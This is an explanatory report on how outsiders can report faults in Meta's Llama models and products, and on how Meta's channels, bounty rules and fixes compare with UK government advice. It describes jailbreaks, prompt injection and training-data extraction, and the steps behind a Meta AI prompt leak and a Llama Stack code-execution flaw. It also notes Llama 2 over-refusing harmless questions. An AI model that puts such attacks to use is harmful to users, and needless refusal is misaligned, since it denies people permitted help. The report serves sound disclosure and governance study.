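# Meta's 2023 statement to the UK government on how to report problems with Llama

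## What the UK government asked and what Meta answered

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked several leading AI companies for statements of their AI safety policies. Meta published its statement in October. In one section, it told outsiders where to report problems with Llama 2, the language model it had released that July. It named a code repository, a form for reporting risky outputs, an email address for reporting forbidden uses, and its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who privately report faults within a published scope.

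Llama 2 belongs to a family of models whose weights people can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives the release date as 18 July 2023. To get the weights through Meta's download page, people had to share contact details and accept the licence.

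A fault report can achieve less when a model's weights are downloadable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for everyone or take it offline. Meta can publish a better version of Llama 2 and ask people to switch, but the copies they have already downloaded will keep working. The UK Government wrote in its summary of the 1 November summit roundtables that nobody can withdraw an open access model that has dangerous capabilities.

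Reports may also never reach Meta. Someone who gets a harmful answer from an app built on Llama 2 will probably complain to the app's maker, if they complain at all. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, its advice to developers who build on the model, therefore has a section on feedback and reporting mechanisms. The think tank New America reviewed the guide in *Responsible Use* (2023) and observed that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in those developers, including trust that they would staff teams to handle users' reports.

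### The request and its dates

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, made the request in September 2023, according to the UK Government press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Before the summit, the UK Government said one aim was to discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. "Frontier" here meant general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day.

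The request covered nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning rules for managing risk as models become more capable
- model evaluations and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including the security of model weights
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
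- research on the risks of AI
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
- controls and audits of training data

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered, and the UK Government's list of policies also includes a seventh company, Inflection.

AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, dates Meta's answer to 20 October 2023, while the government announced the publication of all the policies on 27 October. The dates may both be right, because companies had written to the government before the joint release. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, for instance, reproduces answers from a letter of 5 October. Most likely, 20 October is the date of Meta's own document and 27 October is when it was released with the others, though AGORA does not explain its date.

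The UK Government's *Policy Updates*, on the summit website, linked to Meta's policy under each of the nine headings. AGORA's text is an unofficial plain-text copy from 20 September 2024 and may lack footnotes and tables, according to the archive. It has at least one error that matters to anyone trying to report a fault, which is that the address of the form for risky outputs is missing its underscores.

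### What the government suggested

The UK government released its own catalogue of practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day as the companies' answers. It called the catalogue a "potential menu" and stated that no company had to adopt any particular combination. It used "vulnerabilities" to mean both safety and security issues, so the term covered a model's harmful behaviour as well as conventional software faults.

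For reporting, the government suggested three practices. A company should first have a process for managing vulnerabilities, with a scope as wide as necessary. The process could accept reports of:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards
- prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads
- extraction of private information
- ways of misusing the model that the developer has not yet addressed
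- behaviour that departs substantially from what users intend
- poisoned training data
- bias and discrimination
- poor performance in a particular setting, such as a healthcare chatbot that gives patients wrong information

The government also wanted the route for reports to be clear, user-friendly and publicly described, and said the arrangements must "function effectively". Finally, it suggested that companies develop and publish protocols for deciding whom to tell about a known vulnerability, have ways to inform authorities, law enforcement and other affected organisations, and share general lessons from their reporting programmes.

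The government cautioned that software security practices might not fully apply to AI models. Researchers who find a software bug often notify the company and publish after a delay, which gives the company a reason to fix it in time. The government noted that it can be unclear how to fix a fault in a model, and hard to define in advance what counts as one. If a fix would take very long or is impossible, public disclosure may do more harm than good. This concern is especially relevant to Llama 2, because even a successful fix does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

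Elsewhere in the catalogue, under security controls, the government recommended a legal safe harbour for security researchers who report vulnerabilities. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

### Meta's answer

Meta (2023) began its section on reporting by recognising that feedback remains important after release, even when a model has been tested extensively. People who chat with AI characters or generate images in Meta's consumer apps can use tools in those apps to report responses they consider unsafe or harmful. Meta wrote that humans would review this feedback for policy violations, and that the results would go into "ongoing model training to improve safety and performance over time". This is the most specific commitment in the section, and it concerns Meta's own apps. Developers who run Llama 2 on a private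 server have to build a reporting tool themselves if they want one.

Meta then quoted the fourth of the White House commitments, voluntary promises that it and six other companies had made to the US government in July. This commitment concerns outside reporting of weaknesses. Meta introduced it with a passage that described the commitments as an emerging consensus around things Meta had been "building into our products for years". It used nearly the same passage in three other sections of the statement.

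Meta then wrote that it offered a variety of channels, each suited to a kind of problem, and gave four for Llama 2:

| Kind of problem | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| Issues with the model | Meta's Llama repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
| Risky content generated by the model | A feedback form on Meta's developer site |
| Bugs and security concerns | The information page of Meta's bug bounty programme |
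| Violations of the acceptable use policy, or unlicensed use | A dedicated email address |

For the summit, Meta gave the UK government the same reporting channels that Llama 2 users already had. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, the part of the licence that lists forbidden uses, ends by asking for reports of violations, software bugs and other problems. The version that accompanies the model lists the same four routes in the same order. Meta kept the list for Llama 3, with a different repository address.

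Meta's reporting channels overlap, and Meta gave no rule for choosing among them. A jailbreak that makes Llama 2 produce instructions for a crime, for example, could count as an issue with the model, as risky content or as a security concern.

After the list, Meta described "additional steps" in certain key areas. It said it regularly consulted its Youth Advisory Council and Safety Advisory Council, made up of independent experts in online and child safety, and would continue to work with parents, young people and specialists as it developed generative AI features. These councils advise on product design and don't take fault reports, so this part of the section gives little information about how Meta handles such reports.

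Meta ended the section by arguing for openness. It had released over a thousand models and frameworks in the previous decade, and it reasoned that with thousands of outside contributors it could find risks more quickly and work to reduce them. The argument is partly persuasive, because people who hold the weights can run tests that an outsider with only a chat window cannot, and the government accepted that open access to low-risk models may help public scrutiny. But Meta cited no fault in Llama 2 that outsiders had found and it had then fixed. The argument also concerned models under "open source licences", whereas earlier in the same statement Meta described Llama 2's licence as a "bespoke commercial licence". Finding a fault faster also solves only part of the problem, because nobody can recall the faulty copies.

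Meta's whole answer under the next heading, on monitoring for patterns of misuse after deployment, was "See response above." Read literally, this means that Meta's monitoring consisted of the reporting channels, the advisory councils and the open-source community. Meta could observe use of its own apps directly, but it had offered no way to detect misuse of downloaded copies of Llama 2 other than waiting for people to report it. The government had acknowledged that developers who release weights have less oversight of how others use them, but suggested that they could still try to enforce their licences.

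### Existing practice and promises

Most of what Meta wrote described things it already did or had done, including its in-app tools, the four Llama reporting channels, its councils and its past open releases. Its few promises about future conduct were that humans would review in-app feedback, that the feedback would be used in training, and that work with parents and experts would continue. Meta made no comparable promise about the four Llama channels, such as to read, answer or act on each report, or to keep the channels open for later models. Listing an address for safety reports does imply that somebody reads them, and it is reasonable to hold Meta to that. But the statement does not support a claim that Meta broke its word by answering slowly.

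The government's suggestions show how much Meta left out:

| Government's suggestion | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A process that can accept any class of model vulnerability | Four broad channels, with no list of the faults that qualify |
| A clear and publicly described way to report | Public addresses, with no account of what follows a report |
| A published protocol for sharing vulnerabilities | None |
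| Ways to inform authorities and affected organisations | None for individual reports; elsewhere Meta cited a general White House commitment on information sharing |
| Published lessons from the reporting programme | None |
| Legal safe harbour for security researchers | Not mentioned |

Meta also gave no response times, no deadline for disclosure, and no figures on how many reports it had received or what it had done about them. These gaps make the statement hard to check, but not all of them depart from the government's advice. The government wanted companies to be able to address vulnerabilities quickly but did not specify a number of days. It asked for general lessons, which a company could share without publishing statistics. Meta's answer also became public on the same day as the catalogue, so it would be unfair to treat every omission as a refusal.

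Other companies could be vague too, though not always in the same way. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued for a "responsible disclosure process" through which developers would tell one another about significant risks and how to remedy them. Meta's section on reporting did not address sharing information between companies.

### Which models the fourth commitment covered

Meta's statement describes the Llama 2 channels just after the fourth White House commitment, but the commitment's original text does not support treating the channels as its fulfilment. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by a model, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. This applied only to "systems within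 scope", meaning generative models more powerful overall than any then available. The examples of available models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

The Biden administration announced the commitments on 21 July 2023 (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*), three days after Llama 2 came out. The fourth commitment covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not oblige Meta to do anything for Llama 2, even though the White House had not listed Llama 2 among its examples of released models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, likewise concluded that the commitments left out any system no more capable than GPT-4.

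Meta indicated that the commitments were limited by introducing them as relating to "frontier AI systems" and keeping the words "within scope" in its quotation, but it did not say that its one worked example fell outside that scope. The limit may matter more for later models. Companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so a later Llama model that surpassed everything available in July 2023 would come within scope. A reporting form without a reward would not be enough for such a model, because the commitment requires an incentive or a place in a bug bounty programme.

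### How reviewers judged the statement

Two reviews published within days of the release ranked Meta last. One was *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (31 October 2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an indefinite halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Soares found none of the policies adequate and called Meta's the worst, "far worse than Amazon's". The other was by Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely and summed up Meta's position as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points."

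These verdicts give little information about Meta's reporting channels. Soares had only skimmed the policies, and dismissed vulnerability reporting in general with "Sure; this idea doesn't hurt." Soares also thinks publishing weights already does more harm than good, so Meta was unlikely to score well however it handled reports. Gray thought that written answers offer little to evaluate unless a company disputes the brief or gives a plainly bad answer, and that a meaningful assessment would probably also have to consider the companies' track records and other statements.

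The other review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the government's own catalogue. The group of 15 included researchers from Cambridge and Oxford. They divided the catalogue into 42 practices and gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. At least two people assigned and checked every score. Meta received 48%, or about 40 of 84 points, which the group graded F. Amazon received 58%, OpenAI 74%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, and Anthropic 82%.

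Meta did well on research into risks. It lost most of its points on the security of weights and on the monitoring of misuse, where it had written only "See response above." Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues linked both losses to Meta's stance on open models. Vulnerability reporting accounts for only three of the government's numbered practices, so the total score is a poor guide to that section. The group described its work as a rapid review, and it scored what companies had written, not how well their reporting channels worked.

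The UK government later told Parliament that the published policies would allow public scrutiny of the companies. Meta committed to so little in its text that scrutiny of its reporting channels has to be based on what happened to the reports.

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose about their models and practices. Developers get one point for each indicator they meet, so a point is evidence of disclosure, not of good practice. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, for example, Meta earned a point for disclosing how it acquired training data for Llama 4, but no point on the indicator for naming its main public datasets.

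## Reporting a security bug

The bug bounty programme is the only one of the four Llama reporting channels in the 2023 statement that offers money. Meta created the programme in 2011, long before Llama, and most of its rules deal with accounts, apps and websites. Someone who finds a fault in Llama has to work out how those rules apply to a language model.

### From the form to the payment

A researcher starts with an online form titled "Report a Security Vulnerability" and gets confirmation of receipt on submitting it. Under Meta's programme rules, researchers may report only one issue per form and should not contact staff about it in other ways. Researchers should report a fault as soon as feasible and investigate it with test accounts to avoid touching other people's data.

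Meta's staff then decide which reports to evaluate first, based on risk and other factors. Meta promises to investigate and respond to every valid report, but warns that the volume of reports may delay its follow-up. Meta's *Terms & conditions* say researchers will also receive updates on progress toward a fix, though Meta alone decides when to send them and how much to disclose. Meta sets no deadline for a reply or a fix.

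Meta gives five main reasons for closing a report as invalid:

- The report describes an ordinary software bug that creates no security or privacy risk.
- It points out a missing feature or suggests an improvement.
- It concerns something outside the programme's scope, or outside Meta's control.
- It describes spam or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving something away.
- The issue falls below the bar for a monetary reward.

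Because of the last reason, Meta may close a report as invalid even if the fault is real but minor.

If Meta pays for a report, it pays at least $500. Under Meta's *Payout guidelines*, staff start from a maximum for each kind of bug and deduct for mitigating factors, case by case. When several people report the same bug, Meta normally pays only the first. Meta decides what counts as a duplicate and doesn't have to share details of the earlier report, so anyone who reports the bug later can't check the decision.

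Researchers must give Meta "reasonable time to investigate and mitigate" a bug before they publish anything about it or share it with others. Meta doesn't say how many days are reasonable. When the bug is on Meta's own servers, keeping it private protects users until Meta has fixed it. But other companies run Llama software on their own machines, and a researcher who follows the rule can't warn them in the meantime.

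### Which Llama faults qualify

For language models, Meta wants reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues", and gives leaking or extracting training data as an example. In an extraction attack, someone prompts a model until it repeats text it memorised during training. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's responses to reconstruct information about its training data.

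Meta published this wording after its statement to the UK government. In its review of the programme's work in 2024, Meta wrote that it had opened its generative AI features to bounty researchers in 2023 and had given more details on the scope for language models in 2024. So when Meta directed people with "bugs and security concerns" about Llama 2 to the programme in October 2023, it had not yet given those details.

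Of the faults the UK government wanted companies to take reports of, extraction of private information fits Meta's wording best. Bias and poor performance don't fit, and a jailbreak that produces harmful text but exposes no data probably doesn't either. Meta asks people to send feedback outside the bounty's scope through other channels.

Anyone with Llama's weights can use their own computer to try to extract training data, as often as they like and without Meta noticing. Even if someone reports a leak, fixing the next model won't remove the data from existing copies.

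Two of the technologies listed as in scope on the programme's front page bear on Llama: "Meta AI", which is Meta's chatbot, and "Open source". Meta's more detailed scope table gives only the chatbot's website under "Meta AI" and has no row for open source, so it doesn't specify which code qualifies. "Open source" most naturally refers to faults in code that Meta publishes, including the software for running Llama. Neither entry clearly covers the output of a downloaded Llama model, so a report about the model itself would have to rely on the separate wording about privacy and security issues in language models.

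Apps that other companies build on Llama are mostly out of scope. Meta accepts reports about a third-party app only if the app integrates with Meta's technologies and the fault could affect Meta's user data or systems. The researcher must also have found the fault by passively viewing data sent to or from their own device, or with the app maker's authorisation. If a shop's Llama-based assistant leaked the shop's own customer records, the researcher would normally have to report it to the shop.

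### How many reports Meta pays for

Meta (2025) published its figures for 2025 on 26 November, so they leave out the last weeks of the year. The bottom two rows of this table are calculations from Meta's rounded totals:

| | 2024 | 2025, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Nearly 10,000 | About 13,000 |
| Reports paid | Nearly 600 | Almost 800 |
| Total awards | Over $2.3 million | Over $4 million |
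| Share of reports paid | About 6% | About 6% |
| Average award | About $3,800 | About $5,000 |

Anyone can submit a report, and some of the unpaid ones will have been duplicates, feature requests or ordinary bugs, so the low share of paid reports doesn't show that Meta treats researchers unfairly. But Meta gives no breakdown of why it rejected the others, so we can't tell from the figures how often it turned away a real fault because of the scope rules.

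Neither annual review gives a separate figure for AI reports. For 2024, Meta wrote only that it had received "several impactful reports" about its generative AI tools. The three findings it highlighted for 2025 concerned WhatsApp and Quest headsets. Meta also expanded a pilot in 2025 to reward research beyond traditional security faults, but the pilot focuses on abuse of Meta's platforms. The reviews therefore don't show how many people have used the bounty to report a fault in Llama, or how many of them Meta paid.

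Meta's front page has shown $2,021,160 in awards for part of 2026 and $28,028,301 since the programme began. It doesn't give the number of reports alongside these totals, so readers can't use them to work out the average award or the share of reports that earned one.

Meta's 2026 payout table includes one group of awards that seems to cover AI products:

| Type of bug | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Access to private user content | $130,000 |
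| Access to sensitive internal Meta data | $30,000 |
| Triggering privileged or dangerous actions and modifying sensitive data | $20,000 |
| "Prompt smuggling" | $5,000 |

The term "prompt smuggling" suggests a link to AI, since it presumably means slipping hidden instructions to a model. If that reading is right, Meta pays far more for what an attacker achieves through an AI product than for getting an instruction past the product's defences. That would suit a security programme, but it would give people little reason to look for model weaknesses that don't yet expose anyone's data.

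### The leak of Meta AI prompts

Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, found a bug in the Meta AI website that exposed other users' prompts and the images or text generated from them. He described how it worked in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (2025). He asked the chatbot for an image, chose to edit it, and intercepted the request his browser sent to Meta. The request contained an ID number for the image. When he replaced it with the number of someone else's image, Meta's server sent back that person's prompt and the result.

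The server didn't check whether the person making the request owned the image. An attacker could find valid numbers in shared links, or guess them because they followed a predictable pattern. This was an ordinary web security bug in a Meta product, and Hodkasia didn't have to manipulate the language model to exploit it.

He reported the fault on 26 December 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix 29 days later, on 24 January 2025, and he says the full fix came on 24 April. Meta awarded him $10,000 and told him it had found no evidence of abuse. AppSecure said in a press release that Meta paid a further $4,550 for related issues from the same investigation.

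The process worked in that Meta accepted the report, repaired the fault and paid well above its average award. The fix also protected every user of the website at once. But private prompts remained exposed for four weeks after Meta learned of the fault, and the programme's rules did not require a faster fix.

### The flaw in Llama Stack

The security company Oligo found a fault in Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications with Llama models. Developers install the framework on their own machines. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the fault as CVE-2024-50050.

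Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050* explains that one part of Llama Stack received data over a network connection and unpacked it with Python's "pickle" format, which can run commands while rebuilding objects. If the connection was open to the network, an attacker could send a malicious object and run any code on the server, then steal data or take control of the models running there. The fault affected Meta's default way of running a model in Llama Stack but not the versions from partners such as Amazon.

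Oligo reported the fault on 29 September 2024. Meta made an initial evaluation the next day and released a fix on 10 October in version 0.0.41, which replaced pickle with the safer JSON format. Meta then issued the catalogue entry, on 23 October according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) or 24 October according to Oligo.

Meta responded much faster than it did to the Meta AI leak, but its fix protected only the developers who installed the new version.

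Oligo wrote that Meta's security team replied with contact details and guidelines for disclosing vulnerabilities through a GitHub issue. In its 2023 statement, however, Meta directed security concerns to its bug bounty and reserved GitHub for "issues with the model". The case is evidence that Meta fixes faults in Llama software, but not that it rewards people for finding them, because Oligo's account mentions no bounty payment.

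According to Oligo, Meta rated the fault's severity 6.3 out of 10, or medium, on the CVSS scale, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit a fault with how much damage follows. The security company Snyk rated it critical, at 9.8 on version 3.1 of the scale and 9.3 on version 4.0.

According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), the 6.3 score assumes that the attacker needs some existing privileges on the system and that the attack has only a low impact on the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. A 9.8 score assumes that the attacker needs no privileges and that the impact on all three is high. The disagreement was mainly about how much damage an attack could do, because under the version 3 formula, changing only the three impacts would raise the score from 6.3 to 8.8, while dropping only the need for privileges would raise it to 7.3.

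The higher rating is more convincing on that point, because someone who can run any code on a server can usually do serious harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also rated the technical impact as "total" in its addition to the catalogue entry, though it recorded no known exploitation. The lower rating may better reflect how hard access was, since an attacker first had to reach a connection that many developers would have kept off the public internet. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. The difference matters because many companies use these scores to decide which updates to install first.

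### Legal protection for researchers

The bounty's terms contain a safe harbour, which Meta didn't mention in its 2023 statement. The terms authorise researchers to test products within the programme's scope, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. If a researcher complies with the terms, Meta promises not to sue or complain to law enforcement. It also promises not to pursue clear accidents or good-faith violations. If someone else takes the researcher to court, Meta will make it known that it authorised the work.

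To be protected, researchers must not deliberately open other people's data without consent. If they come across some by accident, they must stop, tell Meta what they saw and delete it. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether a researcher has complied in all respects, so researchers can't be sure before starting work that the main promise will cover them.

The terms also fit Llama poorly. Someone who tests a downloaded model on their own computer isn't breaking into Meta's systems, so they have less need for permission under a hacking law. They may instead worry about breaching the Llama licence, for example by prompting the model for forbidden content to see whether it refuses. Meta waives conflicting terms of service for security research within the bounty's scope, but it doesn't say whether this extends to the Llama licence, and a test for harmful answers probably falls outside that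 scope.

The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Meta no point for safe harbour. To earn the point, a company had to disclose a policy protecting good-faith researchers who look for AI flaws as well as software vulnerabilities, with protection based on standards of conduct and not the company's sole discretion, or state clearly that it had no such policy. Meta's terms don't meet the requirements on AI flaws or discretion. Stanford CRFM's recorded reason was that Meta "does not disclose this information". This is too sweeping a description of the terms, but the score follows from the criterion.

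Stanford CRFM gave Meta one point for an AI bug bounty and another for a responsible disclosure policy. It based the disclosure point on the rule about giving Meta reasonable time. For the bounty, it noted that "Meta AI is included", although the model under review was Llama 4. That point shows that Meta publishes a bounty for its chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of a bounty for people who download Llama.

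### Scoring against the White House commitment

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave Meta 50% on the commitment about outside reporting. They scored 16 companies using only what each had published about itself by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, agreed about 76% of the time, and settled disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

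Of this commitment's two items, Meta earned a point for including its language models in its existing bug bounty, but not for the item on setting up a new bounty, contest or prize. Its score was above the average of 34%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%, while eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising because companies that run bounties have good reason to advertise them. They also cited earlier research suggesting that fear of legal action discourages outsiders from reporting problems.

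Half marks may be too harsh, because companies could meet the commitment with either a new bounty or an existing one. But the commitment also covered unsafe behaviour by models, whereas Meta's bounty covers privacy and security issues. That gap is a better reason to withhold full marks than the lack of a separate bounty. Wang and colleagues also assessed each company's flagship model, whether or not it was powerful enough to be within the commitment's original scope.

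### Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds both the agent and the user's data (Associated Press, *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*, 2026). A security bug could therefore expose much more than a single conversation.

Meta had announced no separate bounty for Muse on its *Bug Bounty blog* by 1 October 2026, but researchers can evidently use the general programme. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), an outside researcher used it to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta then strengthened its safety warning.

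Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, publicised a fault in Muse's Mac app on 21 September, before Meta had fixed it. Malicious software already running under a user's account could change a hidden setting and capture the token that controlled the agent. Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta removed the setting within a day. The first fix for the Meta AI leak had taken 29 days, but this doesn't show that publicity makes Meta act faster, because removing a setting may have been an easier repair. By publicising the fault, Wardle also alerted attackers to it before Mac users had a fix.

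## Reporting a faulty model or a risky output

Meta's 2023 statement said people could report faults in Llama 2, such as harmful text or refusals to answer harmless questions, by opening a public issue in the GitHub repository or using a private form for risky outputs. If the fault appeared in one of Meta's own products, such as the Meta AI chatbot, they could use the report button in the app. The bounty programme is unlikely to pay for these reports because such faults usually aren't security bugs.

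### Choosing where to report

| Route | What to provide | Who can see the report | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue | A description, a short example that reproduces the fault, the output, and details of the computer | Anyone | For its newer repositories, to "do our best to respond in a timely manner" |
| Llama output form | Risky content that the model generated | Meta | Nothing stated in 2023 |
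| In-app report | A response or image the user considers unsafe or harmful | Meta, including human reviewers | Review and use in training, but no reply |

GitHub is a good place to report ordinary faults because other users can confirm them and suggest workarounds. Posting a jailbreak there is risky because it may keep working on downloaded copies indefinitely. The private form is safer, but it leaves no public record of the report, so outsiders have a harder time checking how Meta handles dangerous findings than ordinary faults.

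Meta's promise to the UK government about in-app reports repeats almost word for word a passage from *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a report Meta published in September 2023 when it announced its AI characters and image tools. In the accompanying announcement, *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly*, Meta also said it would use feedback to improve its automatic detection of policy violations. Meta had built the models behind its new text features on Llama 2, so a report about Meta AI could reveal a fault that the downloadable model shared. However, Meta didn't promise to apply any resulting fix to Llama.

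People who use Llama through another company may also be able to report problems to that company. Replicate, which hosts AI models, has a *Report output* form that lets users report a particular response from Llama 2. Replicate promises to investigate and take appropriate action, which is more than Meta promised for its own form. But it says only that it "may" tell the model's author, so Meta might never hear of the fault.

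### The old and new repositories

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it spread its Llama work across several new repositories. Its use policy for that version lists a repository called llama-models as the place to report model issues.

Meta left the original repository open, but its instructions were confusing. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, copied the repository's introductory page in April 2025. At the top of the page, Meta described the repository as deprecated and asked people to use the new ones. Further down, it still told them to report issues with the model at the old address.

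The old repository had 480 open items at that point. Some were proposed code changes, and open items may have received replies, so Meta hadn't necessarily ignored 480 faults. The code was last updated on 26 January 2025, and OpenTrain, a site that compares code for research papers, still showed that date in June 2026. People kept posting, and SourcePulse's *llama by meta-llama* page recorded 11 new issues in 30 days in May 2026. It rated the repository's responsiveness "Inactive".

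By June 2026, Meta had archived its separate Llama 3 and Code Llama repositories, which makes them read-only, but had not archived the original repository. Doing so would at least have stopped people from sending reports to a repository Meta no longer maintained.

Discussion had declined well before then. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / meta-llama / llama issue stats*, people opened 143 issues in the year to February 2025, with an average of 0.77 comments each, compared with 4.88 over the whole record. That is about 110 comments in total, so at least 33 of the issues had none. These figures are only a rough guide, because the record contains 248 issues, while GitHub's running count of issues and code changes had passed 1,100 by May 2024. The averages also don't measure Meta's own replies, since anyone can comment.

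Some of the unanswered posts did not merit a reply, such as blank report templates and requests for help with hacked Facebook accounts. But such posts make serious reports easier to miss. In May 2024, the repository's *Issues* page on GitHub listed a possible content-safety problem in Llama 2's chat model among questions about downloads and access. A user had opened the report on 24 April, and it was still open at least 20 days later. Ecosyste.ms' list of the most common labels included none for safety.

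The llama-models repository was better maintained, at least at first. In January 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / meta-llama/llama-models issues and pull requests* listed several proposed code changes that were closed within about a week, although a user's question was still open after six days. By May 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 116 open items there.

### A complaint that led to a change

Soon after Llama 2 came out, users complained that it refused questions it should have answered. One suspected cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If these instructions call for too much caution, the model may refuse harmless requests.

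Meta wrote in its update notes that it had received community feedback and evaluated the problem. It then recommended running Llama 2 without the default system prompt and removed that prompt from its code, but kept an example for people who wanted to experiment. Meta last edited these notes on 11 August 2023, so it announced the change within 24 days of releasing the model.

Meta responded quickly, which gives its case for openness an example that the 2023 statement lacked. But Meta credited only "the community", without identifying who had complained or where. The complaint was about too much caution, so the response is weak evidence of how Meta handles reports of dangerous outputs.

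In the same notes, Meta said it had updated its scripts to block one way of bypassing the model's safeguards. It didn't attribute this change to an outside report. It also warned that developers should still use separate filters to catch unsafe content.

### The output form after Llama 2

Meta kept the form for risky outputs in its use policies for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. Its Llama 2 policy, which asks users to report problems, was still online in July 2026. Meta still offered the Llama 2 weights for download in August, so it had good reason to keep accepting reports about the old models. But listing the form's address doesn't prove that the form works or that anyone reads the reports, and Meta's newer models are now called Muse instead of Llama.

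The evidence that Meta has maintained ways to report problems is clearer for its own products. In July 2026, Meta had a help page with a form for reporting a source or link in a Meta AI answer.

Meta's lower score for user feedback in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't show that it dropped the Llama form. In the May 2024 edition, Llama 2 earned a point for having a feedback mechanism but none for a summary of the feedback. By December 2025, Stanford CRFM had combined the two requirements, so a developer had to disclose both a way to submit feedback and categorised or aggregate data on what users had submitted. Llama 4 earned no point, but a company with a working form and no published data would also score zero.

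Developers can publish such data without revealing anyone's report. Stanford CRFM's example of an answer that would earn the point lists users' main complaints, such as slow responses, excessive refusals and outdated information.

Llama 4 also did not get the point for disclosing which model behaviours are permitted, restricted or prohibited. Without that disclosure, a user can't easily tell whether an output is a fault or what Meta intended, which makes reports harder to judge.

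### Fixing a model people have already downloaded

Meta can respond to a valid report by training a better version of the model, changing the code around it, or giving developers a filter. Each fix works only if other people install it. Developers who have adapted an old version for their own product may also have to repeat that work on the new one and test it again.

A company that hosts Llama can switch its customers to a newer version. In June 2025, GitHub (2025) retired three older Llama models from GitHub Models, its service for running AI models. It told users of Llama 3 70B, for example, to move to Llama 3.3 70B. GitHub gave better features as the reason, not safety. People with their own copies of the retired models could keep using them.

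US senator Josh Hawley (2023) raised this problem in a letter to Meta about the first LLaMA model in June 2023, a month before Llama 2 came out. He argued that, at least at that stage of the technology, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively to prevent and respond to abuse. Meta, by contrast, defends openness on the grounds that outside contributors help find and fix faults faster.

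Which argument is stronger depends on who suffers from the fault. Meta's argument works well if Llama refuses harmless questions, because its users will want to install the fix. Outsiders can also adapt the weights themselves and share the result, which they can't do with a model that stays on a company's servers. But if a jailbreak makes Llama help with a crime, the person misusing it benefits from the fault and will keep the old copy.

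Meta's separate safety tools reduce the problem for developers who want protection. With Llama 3.1, Meta offered Llama Guard 3, which checks prompts and responses for hazardous content, and Code Shield, which guards against insecure code in the model's output. It also offered Prompt Guard, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers can add a newer filter to an older model without retraining it, so a report about Llama 2 could still lead to better protection for apps that use it. For Llama 4, Meta wrote that developers find such tools most effective when they can tailor them to their own applications. But the tools are optional, so someone running the weights privately can leave them out.

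### What other developers reward

Several other AI developers also decline to pay for most jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden requests) that could expose weaknesses in critical, high-risk areas. Google paid for several kinds of attack on its models, including prompt attacks and training data extraction, but excluded jailbreaks. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no comparable programme.

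OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, prompt injections that make a user's AI agent leak data or take a harmful action, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts some other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear, separate fix.

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Its staff may also move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again. Meta did not describe transferring reports between its Llama channels in this way.

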